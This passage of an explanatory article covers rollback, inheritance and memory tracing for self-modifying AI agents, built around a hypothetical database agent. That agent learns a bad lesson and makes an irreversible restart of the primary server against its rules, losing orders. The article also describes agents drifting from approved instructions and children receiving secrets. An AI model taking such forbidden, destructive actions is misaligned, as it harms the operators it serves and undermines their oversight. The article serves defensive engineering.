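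The first check only confirms that a parent's files match its latest saved version, so a parent can be "clean" even if nobody approved that version. If the database agent had saved "Restart the primary to clear replication lag" in its playbook, it would count as clean and Genesis would copy the lesson.

Step 2 can also introduce errors. Genesis replaces names by matching text, without analysing what each file means, and Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that this method can't guarantee a correct result. If the parent is named Atlas and the company also has a server named Atlas, the child's playbook could refer to a server that doesn't exist.

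Genesis passed all 29 of its tests, and Enoch, the agent that Zhao and Zhao published with it, passed all 753 of its own. In a final check, Genesis created a new child from Enoch, and the child passed its inherited tests. These results are good evidence that the six steps run as described, but not evidence about drift, because the tests ran without a live model and mostly used mocked services, which return prepared answers. A child could pass them all and still ignore rule 11, the ban on restarting the primary during high lag.

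The only real family is a line of four agents with no siblings, all from one development team: Lucy, Adam, Seth and Enoch. Nobody has measured whether Enoch follows its instructions as reliably as Lucy did. All four were created before the format that records a parent's exact version. Even in that format, anyone with write access could change a child's recorded ancestry without leaving a trace. The program that edits an agent's code has broader file access than Zhao and Zhao consider suitable for production use.

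After a child is created, it can look up its parent's later changes and adapt the ones it selects, subject to its own tests and a person's approval. The parent can't push changes to the child. This protects the child from the parent's later mistakes, but also means a correction reaches the child only if someone looks for it. Zhao and Zhao have not yet tested such a transfer from start to finish.

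### What a child should not receive

A child needs its own credentials. If it shares the parent's password, the database log can't show which agent restarted the primary server, and revoking the password locks out both.

A child also needs only the permissions for its own job. One that reports replication lag has to read from the replicas but never has to restart anything. Without permission to restart the primary, it can't break rule 11 even if a later rewrite deletes the rule. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes state-bound authorization, in which a user's original grant sets a permanent ceiling on an agent's authority. That authority can shrink below the ceiling, but evidence the agent produces can't raise it. The scheme comes with a proof that authority doesn't grow, provided that the monitor sees every action and nobody tampers with the monitor. It hasn't been tested in practice.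 The same principle suits a lineage, where no child should have a permission that its parent lacked.

Private memories are harder to exclude, because their contents can move into other files. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term permission laundering for when a paraphrase of a private record enters a shared one and escapes the original restriction. Its memory system links each record to its sources and blocks any record that would share private material more widely. Genesis has no such check. It excludes private files by location, so it would copy a password pasted into a prompt or a customer's name in a playbook lesson. Somebody therefore has to read the body for private facts before the first child is made from it.

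### Starting empty or selecting what is relevant

Costa (2026), in *AgentSpawn*, takes nearly the opposite approach. AgentSpawn's children are short-lived helpers that a coding agent creates when a task becomes too complicated. Each receives the parts of the parent's memory that score above 0.5 for relevance:

$$r = 0.3K + 0.3D + 0.2T + 0.2S$$

K is the share of the task's keywords that appear in the note, D is how closely the note concerns code the task depends on, T is how recent it is, and S is how similar it is in meaning to the task. The formula has no term for whether a note is private or whether the child may use it. Suppose the database agent creates a helper to rebuild db-2. The component scores here are invented:

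| Note in the parent's memory | K | D | T | S | Relevance | Passed on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator password for db-2, saved yesterday | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Warning about restarting the primary, saved last year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |

The helper would receive the password and miss the warning.

On repairs involving several files, selection cut the memory passed to a child from 87,000 tokens to 51,000. Turning selection off lowered task completion by 2%, while turning off the inheritance of skills lowered it by 9% to 12%, so the skills seem to matter more. These results need caution because Costa reports improvements over a single agent of 74% to 97% on three benchmarks but only 49% overall, and an overall figure for the same tasks can't be lower than all of its parts. The tests also didn't measure whether children received secrets or lost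 rules.

The two designs suit different children. A helper that works on one incident for ten minutes needs to know what the parent has already tried. A permanent child can start with an empty memory and relearn some things, and a person can review the parent's most useful lessons and add them to the body beforehand. For a helper, the harness should first remove everything the child isn't allowed to have, then rank the rest by relevance. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends the same order when an agent saves new lessons, so that a lesson isn't saved without permission just because it is useful. Every child should get all twelve rules in full, since they total only 123 words.

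AgentSpawn also lets a parent add a child's new skill to its own library if the skill does well on tests or code-quality measures. A bad skill can therefore spread from a child to its parent and then to the parent's later children, so removing it from the first child alone may not be enough.

### Why restoring the prompt can fail

Tallam argues that restoring the approved prompt becomes less effective at undoing drift the longer it is delayed. His framework, layered mutability, divides an agent into five layers: the model's original training, its later safety training, its self-description, its memory, and any changes the agent makes to its own weights. A change in one layer can spread to others. For example, an agent with a brisk self-description may save different memories from one with a cautious self-description, and those memories remain after someone restores the old description. Tallam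 calls this the ratchet problem.

His experiment from the first section had four conditions. GPT-4.1-mini gave advice on five difficult tasks, such as whether to release a software fix after only a quick test. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Self-description | Memories | Briskness | Thoroughness | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original, cautious | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
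| Edit only | Edited, brisk | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited, brisk | Yes | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original, cautious | Yes | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

After the restoration, 3.4 points of the 5.0-point rise in briskness remained. This is the 68% from the first section, which Tallam calls a hysteresis ratio of 0.68. The ratio depends on what is measured. For thoroughness it is (7.0 − 4.0) / (7.0 − 3.8) = 0.94, so almost none of the lost thoroughness came back.

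Neither number is a useful estimate for other agents. The experiment was small, and the judge came from the same model family as the agent and could see which self-description was active. The memories were also direct requests, such as "if there is uncertainty, compress it".

The experiment shows that memories can outweigh a restored prompt, but its design also leaves open whether the edited prompt caused the agent to collect those memories, which is the other half of the ratchet. In the reverted condition, the model was given only the original description and the saved requests. An agent that had never had the brisk description might have saved the same requests and behaved the same way.

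Tallam addressed some of these problems in a follow-up with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It had ten tasks, three repetitions and no judge. Instead he measured how far each answer's embedding was from the control's answer. This time the memories were 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. The average ratios were 0.78 and 0.80, which looks like a replication, but the underlying distances are less convincing:

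| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited description, no memories | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited description, with memories | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description, with memories | 0.149 | 0.145 |

Unrelated memories moved the answers about as far from the control as the edited description did. The agents may have reacted to the 50 extra items in the prompt, or copied the items' short style. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control and 575 after the restoration. Tallam counted the control's distance from itself as zero, so the study doesn't show how much two ordinary control answers would have differed.

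He has planned a larger study of 2,700 answers, which includes filler text as long as the memories and a condition that both restores the prompt and clears the memory. He notes in the plan that the model receives exactly the same input in this last condition as in the control, so the answers can differ only by chance. This is a better argument for restoring everything together than the 0.68 figure because it follows from how the model works, but it holds only if the model, tools and harness are also the same as before.

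### Restoring memory instead of asking the agent to ignore it

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, compared restoring a snapshot of an agent's memory with leaving the memory alone and telling the agent to disregard everything after a certain date. Their system saves a copy of the whole memory every time the agent writes to it. They ran agents through long conversations, then asked questions that the agents had to answer as if the later parts had never happened.

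On one benchmark, agents with a restored memory snapshot scored 31% to 39% for overlap with the correct answers, depending on the model. Agents that saw the full history and were told to ignore the later part scored 14% to 21%. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters. Larger ones would probably follow the instruction better, but a restored snapshot doesn't contain the later material, so it doesn't need the instruction.

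ChronoMem also accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "undo the update about the trip". It chose the right version only 20.5% of the time on one benchmark and 33.4% on the other, so an operator should name the exact version. After a rollback, it deletes the later snapshots. An investigator may need them, so somebody should copy them before rolling back.

### Rolling back the database agent

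Suppose the primary doesn't come back after the database agent restarts it on 9 April, and the company loses orders that neither replica had copied. The company uses the log to trace the restart to lesson 41, "Restart the primary to clear replication lag", which the agent wrote on 3 March. The last signed baseline is from 1 March. The agent then created a child for a second database on 20 March, and the company moved its nightly backup from 02:00 to 04:00 on 25 March.

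The administrator could proceed as follows:

1. Pause the agent and its child, withdraw their permission to restart servers, and cancel any tasks they have scheduled.
2. Copy their current files, memories and logs to a place where neither can write.
3. Find the last good version, which is the one from 1 March.
4. Restore the prompt, playbook, tool definitions, settings and memory from that date as one set, and compare them with the signed hashes.
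5. Quarantine every lesson the agent has written since, so that the harness can't retrieve it but a person can still read it.
6. Trace everything that came from lesson 41 and repair or remove it.
7. Rerun all the checks under present conditions.
8. Approve the result as a new baseline and return the agent to work in stages.

The third step is easy to get wrong under pressure. The 8 April version is the latest one before the accident, but it already contains lesson 41. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* advises companies to designate a known-good version in advance to return to, because the previous version may have been in use for only an hour. It also recommends restoring the known-good version in under five minutes and rehearsing the procedure every quarter. The first five steps could run that quickly if automated. Tracing takes longer,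 but the quarantine limits the harm in the meantime.

The fourth step may not be fully possible. The manifest of 1 March listed the playbook, prompt, tools and settings, but no memory. Unless the harness saved a separate memory snapshot, the safest choice is to start with an empty memory. The harness also can't roll back tools on other companies' servers. If the supplier of the lag tool has changed its description, the harness can reject the new text but can't restore the old tool.

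The restored playbook would fail the checks in step 7 because rule 3 still gives 02:00 as the backup time, so at 04:00 the agent would treat normal lag on db-3 as a failure. Zhang and colleagues, whose permission programs became outdated in a similar way, suggest recording which rules were in force at each test so that people know when an old pass is no longer valid. If no stored version passes, the agent should stay paused until someone repairs one.

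For the last step, AWS suggests sending 5% to 10% of requests to a new version at first. A database agent doesn't have a stream of similar requests to divide, so the administrator might instead let it diagnose problems for a week while a person carries out the repairs. The administrator can restore the quarantined lessons one at a time after review. Some will be worth keeping, such as a note about the new backup time.

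### Tracing what came from a bad lesson

By April, lesson 41 may have affected much more than the playbook. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* lists summaries, search indexes, skills, permissions, saved plans and shared files among the things a rollback has to cover. It also advises operators to record where each item came from before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find the other affected items. The items below are invented, and their treatment broadly follows the rules in MemTX.

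| What came from lesson 41 | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A note that db-1 "restarts safely" | Withdraw it permanently |
| A monthly summary that recommends restarts | Withdraw it and write a new one from the remaining records |
| A "quick recovery" skill with a restart script | Withdraw it, rewrite it and test it |
| A setting that lets the agent restart servers without asking | Restore the approved setting |
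| The child created on 20 March | Keep it paused and apply the whole procedure to its own files |
| The restart on 9 April | Record it as irreversible and deal with the consequences |

Ordinary memory systems handle changes to source records badly. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or replaced source records in six such systems. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the items the agent had derived from those records remained available to it.

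The paper's own method withdraws everything that came from the bad source before trying to repair any of it, because the agent could otherwise keep using faulty items while they await repair. If the records of which items came from which are complete, no affected item stays in use. This follows from the method's design and is not an experimental finding. In the experiments, the method restored between 5% and 45% of the items it classified as repairable, so an operator should expect to lose useful material permanently.

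Small gaps in the records matter a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links between items and their sources, 17.7% of the affected items escaped withdrawal. One missing link can hide everything further down the chain. If an item is connected to the bad source by a single chain of d links, and each link is missing with probability p, the chance that a search misses it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^d$$

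With d = 19, this formula comes close to all their results:

| Links missing | Predicted share missed | Measured share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 32% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 62% | 61.8% |

The 19 is only a fitted value, and real items often have several sources, but it suggests why a record that is 99% complete is not nearly good enough for a memory with long chains. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in MemTX, which can't repair anything derived without a record. An operator who doubts the records can also quarantine by date, as in step 5 above, to catch unrecorded bad lessons at the expense of losing some good ones.

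The search has to follow copies in every direction, including any skills a child has returned to its parent. The incident report should list the items the administrator found and repaired and the places they couldn't inspect, such as another company's agent that had received the same advice.

### What cannot be undone

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, separates three kinds of rollback. An operator can reverse a change to the agent's stored state, compensate for a partly completed task, or undo an effect on the outside world. The survey found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that undoing outside effects was even rarer. Some effects can't be reversed. Restoring the playbook doesn't bring back the lost orders, though the company may be able to reconstruct some of them from payment records. A sent message can't be unsent,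 and if a child has seen a password it shouldn't have, the only remedy is to change the password.

If the administrator pauses an agent while it is sending a restart command, it may be unclear whether the command reached the server. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes AID-Guard, a system that allows a second attempt at an action only after confirming that the first had no effect. The administrator should make the same check before letting a restored agent resume its work.

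Since a rollback can't undo these effects, some protection has to come before the action. MemTX blocks irreversible tool calls while a relevant change to memory is awaiting confirmation. In tests with five models, it was the only one of nine methods that led to no harm with any model, although Li and colleagues designed the tests around the failures it addresses. MemTX probably wouldn't have prevented the accident on 9 April. The agent had accepted lesson 41 five weeks earlier, so nothing was awaiting confirmation, and MemTX doesn't check that every belief behind an action is sound. A permission setting that blocks restarts of the primary while lag exceeds 30 seconds would have stopped the command, regardless of what the agent had learned.
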